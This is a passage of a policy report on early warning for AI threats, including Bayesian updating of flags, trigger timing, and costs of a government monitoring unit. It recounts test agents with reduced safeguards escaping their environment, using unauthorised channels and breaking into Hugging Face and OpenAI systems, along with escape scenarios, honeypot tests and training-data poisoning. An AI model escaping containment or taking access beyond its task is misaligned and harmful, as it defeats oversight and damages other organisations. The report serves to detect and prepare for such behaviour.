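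Analysts would tell the minister responsible for water, who could order companies to keep manual controls. If that work takes three years, a flag in 2031 leaves about two years to spare, while a flag in 2034 comes about a year too late. Analysts should drop any flag that would not change an official's decision.

The laboratory might instead double its capacity and hire more researchers. Analysts would then have to reconsider the scenario, because automated research may need extra people to supervise it, which would make falling staff numbers the wrong indicator.

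### Three related methods

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, use a similar method for emergencies that leave a government little time. They name a threat, describe a plausible scenario, list ways the US government could detect and respond to it, and look for gaps. They do this for loss of control, a foreign state stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

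In their loss-of-control scenario, a company's previous model made its AI research two to three times faster, and its new model makes it ten times faster. Tests show that the new model can find flaws in the software that contains it, and safety staff fear it will soon hack its way out. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. Officials have heard of the danger but rank it below China and AI weapons.

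This attention to who would notice and whom they would call is the method's main strength. Wasil and colleagues also recommend "red-lines" or "triggers" that would activate an emergency plan, and regular drills to test it. Their scenario suggests a possible trigger. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the scenario's figure for the previous model, though the two measure slightly different things. An official with this scenario on file would have good reason to ask Anthropic what its next model can do.

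In *Future-Back Threat Modeling*, Vu (2026) starts from a loss an organisation might suffer and asks which assumptions make it seem unlikely today. For example, a company that tests AI agents may assume they cannot reach the internet. It could check this by placing a decoy server outside the test environment and watching whether an agent connects to it. Managers then use the evidence to decide which safeguards to add.

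Vu describes this as a sequence from flags to gates to controls. His gates are points where managers review evidence, whereas a gate in threatcasting is the protective action itself, so an agency using both methods would have to choose one meaning. Vu's example of a hypothetical financial-technology company shows how to use his method, but not whether it finds dangers that ordinary security tests miss.

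The program that Vanatta and Johnson propose would automate part of the work by searching for flags, issuing warnings and helping to correct a scenario's logic. It could check thousands of public sources every day, which no analyst could do. But it would find only what people publish, and a vague flag such as "economic incentives drive AI development" would match something every hour. It might also treat 50 articles about one leak as 50 separate signs, so a person should confirm that each match describes a new event.

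### How far a flag should move a judgment

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a threat after a flag appears:

P(threat | flag) = P(flag | threat) × P(threat) / P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has a secret programme to automate AI research. If the programme exists, they expect to see the laboratory flag in 60 per cent of cases. If it does not, they still expect to see the flag in 10 per cent of cases, because laboratories also buy chips and lay off staff for ordinary reasons.

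Among 1,000 rivals like this one, 50 would have a programme, and 30 of those would show the flag. Of the 950 without a programme, 95 would also show it. So 125 rivals would show the flag, and 30 of them, or 24 per cent, would have a programme. Seeing the flag raises the probability nearly fivefold, from 5 per cent to 24 per cent, but the threat is still "unlikely" on the American scale.

Suppose the laboratory also stops publishing papers on how it trains its models. If this flag has the same two rates and is independent of the first, 18 of the 30 real programmes and 9.5 of the 95 harmless cases show both flags. The probability rises to 18 ÷ 27.5, or about 65 per cent, which is "likely". Analysts can reach the same answer more quickly with odds. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6, so odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19 and then 36 to 19.

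The absence of a flag is evidence too. If the laboratory flag did not appear by its date, the probability would fall from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has a record of past programmes to automate AI research from which to calculate them. Small changes in the inputs also change the results a great deal. If harmless laboratories showed each flag 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the results would be 14 per cent after one flag and 32 per cent after two. Analysts could improve their estimate of that rate with fairly little work by counting how many ordinary laboratories showed the same pattern in recent years.

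The calculation also assumes that the two flags are independent, which they may not be. A merger of two laboratories could double computing capacity, lead to layoffs and interrupt publication at the same time. If half of the harmless cases with the first flag also show the second for reasons like this, 47.5 harmless cases show both flags, alongside the 18 real ones. The probability is then only 27 per cent, and the second flag adds three percentage points instead of 41.

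Measurements of AI progress can also overlap. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI derives a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks. Both sets of tasks test how well models work with code, so an analyst should not count them as two independent signs that AI is improving generally.

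### How early the trigger has to be

A government needs to receive a warning while it still has time to respond. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, analysts can calculate the level at which to raise the alarm:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose officials decide that AI would become dangerous in a rival's hands once it could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Suppose also that they need 12 months to respond. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in that period, so the trigger for responding is a time horizon of 20 hours (160 ÷ 8).

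Current tests cannot reliably show when a model passes that level. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes 12 hours. The table shows how the trigger changes with the response time and with three of the doubling times analysts could take from METR's data.

| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
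|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | about half an hour |

If the four-month rate is right, a government that needs two years to respond should have started when models reached the 2.5-hour level, which they passed around the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A government that can respond in six months may wait much longer, but its trigger is even further beyond the range the tests can measure.

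One solution is to treat the top of the measurable range as the trigger. METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would reach 160 hours a little over 13 months later, around the middle of 2027, or earlier if the true figure was well above 16. Officials who needed a year to prepare would therefore have had to begin in mid-2026.

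The response time must also include any delay before the agency learns about a model. If a company uses a model internally for four months before outsiders test it, officials who need 12 months to act need 16 months' notice, and the trigger falls from 20 hours to 10.

The formula is least reliable for the danger the minister asked about, because automated AI research could shorten the doubling time. If officials set the trigger using a doubling time of four months, and the doubling time then fell to two, AI would be able to complete 160-hour tasks six months after the trigger instead of 12. Analysts should therefore recalculate the trigger whenever the trend changes, and tell officials how much notice they would lose if progress sped up.

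### AI hacking in 2026

Events in 2026 can be used to test the procedure. AI developers and governments published several dated pieces of evidence that models were becoming dangerously good at hacking, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack usually said to have begun on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Time from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | 5 months before |
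| April | AISI sees a model complete a simulated attack on a company network | about 3 months before |
| May | AISI reports stronger results and a faster trend | about 2 months before |
| 22 June | Five Eyes cyber agencies warn business leaders | 19 days before |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 27 days after |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 52 days after |

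OpenAI anticipated the first step in its *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card*, which said the company expected its models to reach the High level "in the near future". It first applied that level to a launch in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3‑Codex* that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached High, but it activated the safeguards anyway. This was sensible, because waiting for proof would have used up part of the warning time.

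AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided stronger evidence in April. It describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

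By May a newer version of the same model had finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. An agency that tested each model only at release would have missed this improvement.

AISI's trend figures would have helped much less. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a British official who wanted a year's notice of a model able to do 20-hour tasks would have needed to set the trigger at about 7 hours. At AISI's February estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the trigger would have been 3.4 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released that September, had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. Extrapolating from that model, the official would have expected 20-hour tasks in about four years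 at the November rate, or two and a half at the February rate, but Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour simulation in April.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different tests. AISI's time horizons require 80 per cent success and limit how much text a model can process on each task, while Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten with up to 40 times that limit. Three successes in ten may be enough for an attacker who can buy more computing and keep trying. The official should have asked AISI to track when models first succeed at a task as well as when they do so reliably.

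In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (June 2026), the heads of the alliance's cyber agencies warned business leaders that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urged companies to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, limit access and rehearse their response to an attack.

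Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, called the statement light on details and mostly a repetition of standard advice. The Australian commentary *Five Eyes, ASIO warnings are not separate. Nor should our response be*, in The Strategist, adds that slogans such as "secure by design" need a framework behind them to become standards. A company could install an update within 19 days but could hardly replace its old software in that time.

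CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, had already taken a more specific step. Satter reports that earlier in June it cut government officials' deadline for dealing with serious software flaws to three days, citing AI threats. This is close to what the joined procedure requires, because a named group of officials received a clear instruction with a deadline. So for defenders worried about criminals using AI, the warning came in time for quick repairs but probably not for larger ones.

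The Five Eyes statement is about malicious actors and adversaries, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models with reduced safeguards that communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. According to CyberScoop, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent was mainly responsible.

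METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

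Neither of AISI's two posts mentions that a model might break out of a test, and the Five Eyes agencies did not warn of it either. However, the safety staff in the 2024 scenario from Wasil and colleagues feared this. An agency that had kept that scenario on file could have read AISI's April results as a flag for two threats, criminals with better tools and agents that escape, and asked developers how they isolated their tests.

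OpenAI was in a much better position to act. Axios reports that the company saw warning signs weeks before the breach, and CyberScoop reports that it resumed its evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI may have believed that it had fixed the problem. If it had followed Vu's method, it would have restarted only after testing the assumption that its agents could not reach outside systems.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the breach when Hugging Face announced it. Three days later OpenAI linked an intrusion into its own systems to its security tests. It learned that the two incidents were the same only the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they were already cancelled. By the end of the month Hugging Face had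 published a detailed report, while OpenAI had published only seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

A government that had waited for a model to reach the Critical level would have acted too late. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this conclusion the next day. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, confirmed the designation.

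But Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. One of the two models that did, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the High level. The danger came from a combination of hacking skill, reduced safeguards, many agents working together and a weak barrier around the test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards during training.

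In the last step of the procedure, analysts revise the scenario. They could now add a flag like this:

> An AI agent in a test obtains a password, network connection or computer that its task does not give it.

The company's head of security should hear about this flag within an hour and decide whether to stop the test. A government office should hear about it within a day and decide whether to alert other companies. The flag is much easier to judge than a general statement about AI and hacking, and it could appear before the agents reach anyone else's systems.

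OpenAI later tested for this kind of behaviour. It placed tempting targets around very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether models attacked those targets instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself in a simulated environment.

### The five per cent argument

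Most flags will leave a government uncertain, so it needs a rule for acting on low probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give two reasons for their claim that a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years obliges governments to prepare: credible evidence shows that such systems are possible, and the consequences would be enormous. Written out in full, the argument needs two more premises:

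1. The chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years is at least 5 per cent.
2. Its arrival could cause enormous harm.
3. Preparation now would prevent some of that harm.
4. Preparation would cost less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

The first premise is hard to prove, but 5 per cent looks cautious compared with the 2025 Metaculus forecasts that AGI was about five years away. Few people would deny the second premise, since even those who expect great benefits from AGI usually admit that a hostile state or a system outside human control could do terrible damage. Most disagreement is therefore likely to be about the last two premises.

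Decision theorists often express the fourth as a simple rule, which is to act when

probability × loss > cost

Suppose a disaster involving AGI would cost $1 trillion. If the probability of AGI is 5 per cent and AGI always leads to the disaster, the expected loss is $50 billion. A programme that always prevents the disaster is then worth up to that amount. If AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of causing the disaster, the expected loss falls to $5 billion, and a programme that would prevent a tenth of that loss is worth $500 million. A $100 million programme of monitoring and planning would still be worth funding, but a $2 billion one would not.

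The argument therefore strongly supports the modest conclusion that Cass-Beggs and da Mota draw from it, that governments should have plans ready. It gives weaker support to measures that demand far more than planning, such as the Ottawa report's proposal to hold back AGI worldwide. That proposal might be right, but its supporters would need a better estimate than "at least 5 per cent".

Some losses also don't fit easily into the rule. Some people would count human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, and then any probability of it above zero would justify any cost. The rule could no longer help a minister choose between two programmes. She would have to compare how much each one reduces the danger for the same money, and check whether either might increase it. A crash programme to build AGI first, for example, might lead a rival to do the same.

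### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

A government that applied the five per cent argument to every possible disaster would always be preparing for the worst. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, warned against this in his article *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), where he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Constant worst-case planning is expensive, and officials soon learn to ignore it.

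Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, leaders usually made the most serious mistakes, and collectors and analysts made them less often. Leaders have to make decisions when the evidence is ambiguous, and they tend to interpret it to fit what they already believe. Reorganising the agencies does little about either problem, and reforms that reduce one kind of error tend to increase another.

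In the earlier example of 1,000 rivals, an agency that warns whenever it sees one flag catches 30 of the 50 real programmes but raises 95 false alarms. If it waits for two independent flags, it raises only 9 or 10 false alarms but catches just 18 programmes. Changing the rule for when to warn only reduces false alarms by missing more programmes, or the reverse. To reduce both errors, the agency needs flags that better separate real threats from harmless activity.

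False alarms had lowered the Americans' guard before Pearl Harbor, and something similar happened to Israel in 1973. That spring it mobilised some of its forces because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. When similar preparations began in the autumn, Israeli leaders delayed full mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. A false alarm about AI could do more direct damage by provoking the conflict that participants in the Ottawa workshop feared.

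Other scholars are more hopeful. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers learned enough about Japan's plan that the US Navy could set an ambush. Levite concludes that good intelligence collection can prevent surprise, and that the Americans had received no comparable warning before Pearl Harbor. His argument is compatible with Betts's if Betts means only that some failures will always occur, because an agency that sometimes fails can still prevent a particular disaster.

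In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl finds that broad strategic warnings rarely stop attacks, and that officials succeed more often when they receive precise intelligence and are willing to listen. The Five Eyes statement fits his description of a broad warning. The flag about an agent obtaining a password would be much more precise but would arrive later, so a government needs both. It could respond to the broad warning by improving its defences and finding out whom to call, then use the precise one to decide when to act.

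Agencies can also reduce the cost of false alarms by recommending cheap actions when a threat is unlikely and expensive ones only when it is more likely. An action that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking once the threat is more than 10 per cent likely, while one that costs half the loss is worth taking above 50 per cent. In the example of the rival's laboratory, one flag raised the probability to 24 per cent, enough to justify extra collection and a quiet check of the water companies' manual controls. Two independent flags raised it to 65 per cent, which could justify costly emergency restrictions on chip exports.

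Ministers could agree to these thresholds before any flag appears. They could still refuse to act when a threshold was met, as Betts would expect, but they would have to explain why they no longer accepted a rule they had approved.

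## The staff, access, money and authority agencies would need

A government that has agreed on its thresholds still needs people to write the flags, test the models and take the results to the right official. The 2017 workshop and the published budgets of two testing institutes give a rough idea of what this would cost. Costs below without a named source are this report's estimates.

### The price of a threatcast

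The table prices the time that the participants and the four researchers spent on Threatcasting West.

| Work | Person-days | Cost at $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop: 47 people for two days | 94 | $94,000 |
| Separate analysis: four people for 30 days | 120 | $120,000 |
| Comparing results: four people for one day | 4 | $4,000 |
| Research and writing: four people for 60 days | 240 | $240,000 |
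| Total | 458 | $458,000 |

The table counts all four researchers as working full time to the end. If only one of them did the writing, the total falls to 278 days. Neither figure includes the venue, travel, expert talks or preparation. The participants account for only a fifth of the time, so an agency would save little time by inviting fewer of them.

The delay is a bigger problem than the money. The work after the workshop takes 91 days. By METR's fastest estimate, AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) doubles every 89 days, so it would double before the researchers finished writing. It would grow by about two thirds if the doubling time is four months, and by a third if it is seven. A story set in 2036 could still be useful after that delay, but a flag expected in the first year might appear before anyone had published it.

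An agency could have usable flags within two weeks if it made three changes. First, it would decide on the question and record the expert talks in advance, replacing old talks every month or so. Second, it would add spaces to the workbook for a date, a threshold and a data source. Third, it would free four analysts for eight days, with three days to read the stories separately, one to compare them and four to write a short note. Including the workshop, this would take 126 person-days, and AI's time horizon would grow by only about a tenth in those two weeks.

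The short note would miss some of what a longer study finds, because the 2017 researchers needed time to see themes that no single group had written down. Researchers could still look for those themes afterwards. When a flag appeared, the four people who wrote the story could meet for a day to revise it, which would cost about $4,000.

### What Britain and the United States spend on testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, because the unit can also spend half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

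Transformer reports that CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. AISI may therefore spend nearly twice as much per person, presumably on computing, outside contracts and pay. An AP story in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the funding gap at eightfold, but it leaves out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

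AISI's extra money seems to produce results. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this comparison does not show which institute is better at the work.

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has previously recommended a staff of 184, which works out to about $457,000 per person. It argues that the government has no institution able to keep up with technical signs of automated AI research, explain them to leaders and coordinate a response, and that such an institution would help with other AI risks even if full automation never came. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Britain, a smaller country, already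 spends about as much on testing models that mostly come from American companies, which is probably the best evidence that these sums are reasonable.

A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year, less than a quarter of IFP's minimum. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a July hearing that the real need would be nearer $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrawn it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact figure. But Transformer attributes the lower sum to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

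Money alone will not solve the staffing problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in industry. He wants to bring them into government for "tours of duty". Short stays suit this field because an engineer who left a frontier laboratory five years ago may know little about how it works today.

### A monitoring unit of 40 people

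CAISI tests models but does not run spies or write intelligence assessments, so an agency would need its own unit to combine test results with secret reports and issue warnings. The unit could reasonably start with 40 people: 12 intelligence analysts, ten machine-learning engineers, five specialists in chips, energy and trade, four in cyber security, three in biology, three forecasters and three people to deal with companies and allies. Some of the analysts would also learn to run threatcasts.

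| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at $300,000, including overheads | $12.0 million |
| Timing people on long tasks | 50 tasks of 160 hours, three people on each, at $150 an hour | $3.6 million |
| Computing for tests | 30 models on short tasks, the best ten on long ones | $3.1 million |
| Data | Satellite images, trade records, job advertisements | $1.5 million |
| Secure offices and clearances | Space for the whole unit | $1.0 million |
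| Threatcasts | Four short ones | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $21.7 million |

The least familiar expense is paying people to do test tasks. METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours, and a new one is of little use until skilled people have done it to show how long it takes. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $24,000. The computing estimate allows for about 1,800 attempts per model on the short tasks, at $20 per attempt, and four attempts by each of the ten best models on every long task, at $1,000 per attempt. These prices could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because long attempts vary widely in how much computing they use.

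The unit could cut its costs by nearly half if CAISI or AISI ran all the tests and shared the full results. But with no engineers of its own, it might not notice when a test had stopped working, so keeping three or four would be a cheap precaution.

Security clearances could delay the unit by months. Much of the work on released models and public data is unclassified, so new engineers could start with that while investigators checked their backgrounds. Only staff who compare test results with intercepted messages or reports from human sources would need the highest clearance. The agency would also have to resolve conflicts of interest before hiring anyone, since an engineer with shares in Anthropic should not judge whether Anthropic has automated its research.

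The unit also needs access to models before their release and a route to leaders. IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and considers this and the centre's autonomy more important than its size. A monitoring unit needs the same arrangement, so that a flag that reaches an AI company's head of security within an hour does not then spend three weeks in an agency's editing process.

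### Work that AI tools could take over

AI tools could already do much of the unit's routine work. They could translate foreign job advertisements and procurement notices, run tests overnight, record 50 articles about one leak as a single event, and sort passages from threatcasting workbooks by theme. They could also draft the strongest case against an analyst's conclusion, which colleagues are often too polite or too busy to make.

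People should still choose the thresholds, judge the motives of human sources and set the level of confidence, because METR found models weakest on tasks that require judgment. An agency could test this division of work between people and AI by giving the 2017 workbooks to an AI tool and to four new analysts, then asking a fifth analyst to compare the themes they found without knowing where each theme came from.

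Adversaries can also plant material for the tools to find. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 English-language items from a pro-Kremlin network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The auditors also got an open model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. An analyst who asks such a model to summarise the evidence on a disputed event may receive Moscow's version without any sign of where it came from.

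Satellite images can also be faked. In July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let anyone generate false ones, and within a day people were circulating images that purported to show fires at Iran's main oil terminal. A unit that uses satellite images to count data centres should therefore buy them directly from satellite operators and ignore copies from the internet. It should also use AI models from more than one developer so that it doesn't, for example, rely only on an OpenAI tool to assess OpenAI's progress.

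### What national security practitioners say is missing

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

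Respondents to an IST survey named three organisational problems among the main shortfalls in defending against AI threats: speed of response (59 per cent), legal and regulatory frameworks (48 per cent), and coordination between government and companies (38 per cent). One respondent wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still."

The respondents also told IST that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign that people are losing control of an AI system. If so, an agency could build the monitoring unit and spot the right flag, but no institution would be ready to act on it. The respondents agreed much less about how likely a loss of control is. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent.

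The percentages describe these 111 people, not the whole profession. More than 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who choose that work may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. But the survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in, so that incident cannot have raised the percentages. If the survey were repeated today, more people might well name speed of response.

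### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 US President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff.

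In his announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump tells the Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The announcement does not list warning among the Force's purposes, and it does not mention a budget, staff or monitoring. ETV Bharat also notes that Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator, has no background in the technology industry, so he will depend heavily on his advisers.

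The Force's charter comes closer to warning. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and will recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. It has 120 days to report, which means around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

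The visible progress so far concerns the companies. On 3 December members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the agreed deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

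The check on unexpected access is well chosen because it targets what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But none of these commitments requires a company or its auditor to tell the government the results. An auditor could see an agent obtain a forbidden password and report it to the board in January without telling the intelligence agencies, which might then learn of it only from the press. To prevent this, the Force could ask each company to name a person who will pass on such findings within a day.

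### A weekly council, an Australian mission and a technical reserve

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the AI companies and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with scenarios, evidence for and against them, gaps and recommended steps.

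The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly says this would need no new agency or law, and she points to a collaboration she ran at CISA in which competing technology companies shared information about threats. She acknowledges that the collaboration lacked a regular rhythm and a way to force decisions.

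Her council would address the survey's complaint about speed, and answering its central question would be close to a threatcasting exercise. Asking that question every week would also risk false alarms. If each weekly assessment had a 2 per cent chance of raising a serious false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65 per cent. The council could reduce the damage from false alarms by attaching a probability to each scenario and scoring its forecasts every few months.

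Company leaders may also withhold information in a joint meeting. In July, OpenAI would have had to describe its suspicions about its own agents in front of Anthropic, a direct competitor. The official in charge could hear each company separately beforehand and tell the others only what they need to know to protect themselves.

The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar* urges Australia's Office of National Intelligence to create a standing team, called an "extreme global threats mission", that would collect data on catastrophic risks across the ten intelligence agencies, produce a recurring national assessment and lead a Five Eyes working group. The team would cover AI alongside nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and solar storms. The article also suggests adding these risks to the office's legal duties, because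 the 2018 act that governs it does not mention them.

A team with that remit would be less likely to miss an accident than one that looks only for hostile states, because it would also study hazards that nobody intends, such as solar storms. But AI changes far faster than the climate, and a recurring national assessment of everything from volcanoes to software could easily be out of date on AI by the time it appeared. The AI section would need separate updates at least once a month.

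None of these bodies could keep enough specialists on staff for a large emergency. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and their co-authors expect several kinds of AI crisis in which days matter, while federal hiring typically takes months. Their main remedy is a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from industry, universities and nonprofits who already hold clearances and can join the government at short notice. They also recommend contracts that agencies sign in advance and activate in a crisis, faster clearances, and an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already employs.

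OpenAI took nine days to trace the July break-in to its own agents. Reservists who could report within two days might have helped Hugging Face compare its records with those of the AI developers, whereas someone who applied for a government job that week would probably have started in the autumn. A corps of 100 reservists training for ten days a year would cost about $1 million in pay, plus clearances. The government would have to choose them carefully, because many of the best candidates work for the companies they might have to investigate.

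The director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, already helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He could start on the reserve before the Force issues its report.

### What American agencies may collect at home

The National Security Act of 1947 bars the CIA from internal security work and denies it police and subpoena powers. Executive Order 12333 counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. The government generally needs an order from a special court to intercept an American's communications in the United States for intelligence purposes, and the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

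An American company training a dangerous model is not a foreign power or an agent of one, so intelligence agencies cannot plant an informant in its research team simply because its work might change the balance of power. They can still read what the company publishes and accept what it chooses to give them, and the FBI can investigate a foreign spy on its staff.

Congress could fill part of the gap without loosening these limits by requiring companies to report to a civilian department. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. IFP recommends such transparency laws, though it does not want them to force companies to publish detailed measures of their automated research. Commerce could pass the technical findings to the monitoring unit and withhold the rest.

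That separation would matter because AI companies hold enormous numbers of private conversations between users and their models, and a programme that began by collecting test results could drift towards collecting those too. Even public information has become more revealing. 87 per cent of IST's respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive facts from open sources. A law could limit the unit to information about models and their behaviour, forbid it to receive users' conversations, and let an inspector general check its files.

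Companies may also worry that what they volunteer will reach a prosecutor. On 5 November 2026, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force includes the FBI and is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A company's lawyer might therefore advise against giving an early, frank account of an accident. The government could encourage such accounts by promising not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company unless the company acted deliberately.

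### Who should lead

US officials have been arguing since at least June about who should evaluate AI models. That month, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some of their colleagues complained that Executive Order 14409 had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies wanted a larger part in evaluating models because of the risks to cyber and national security.

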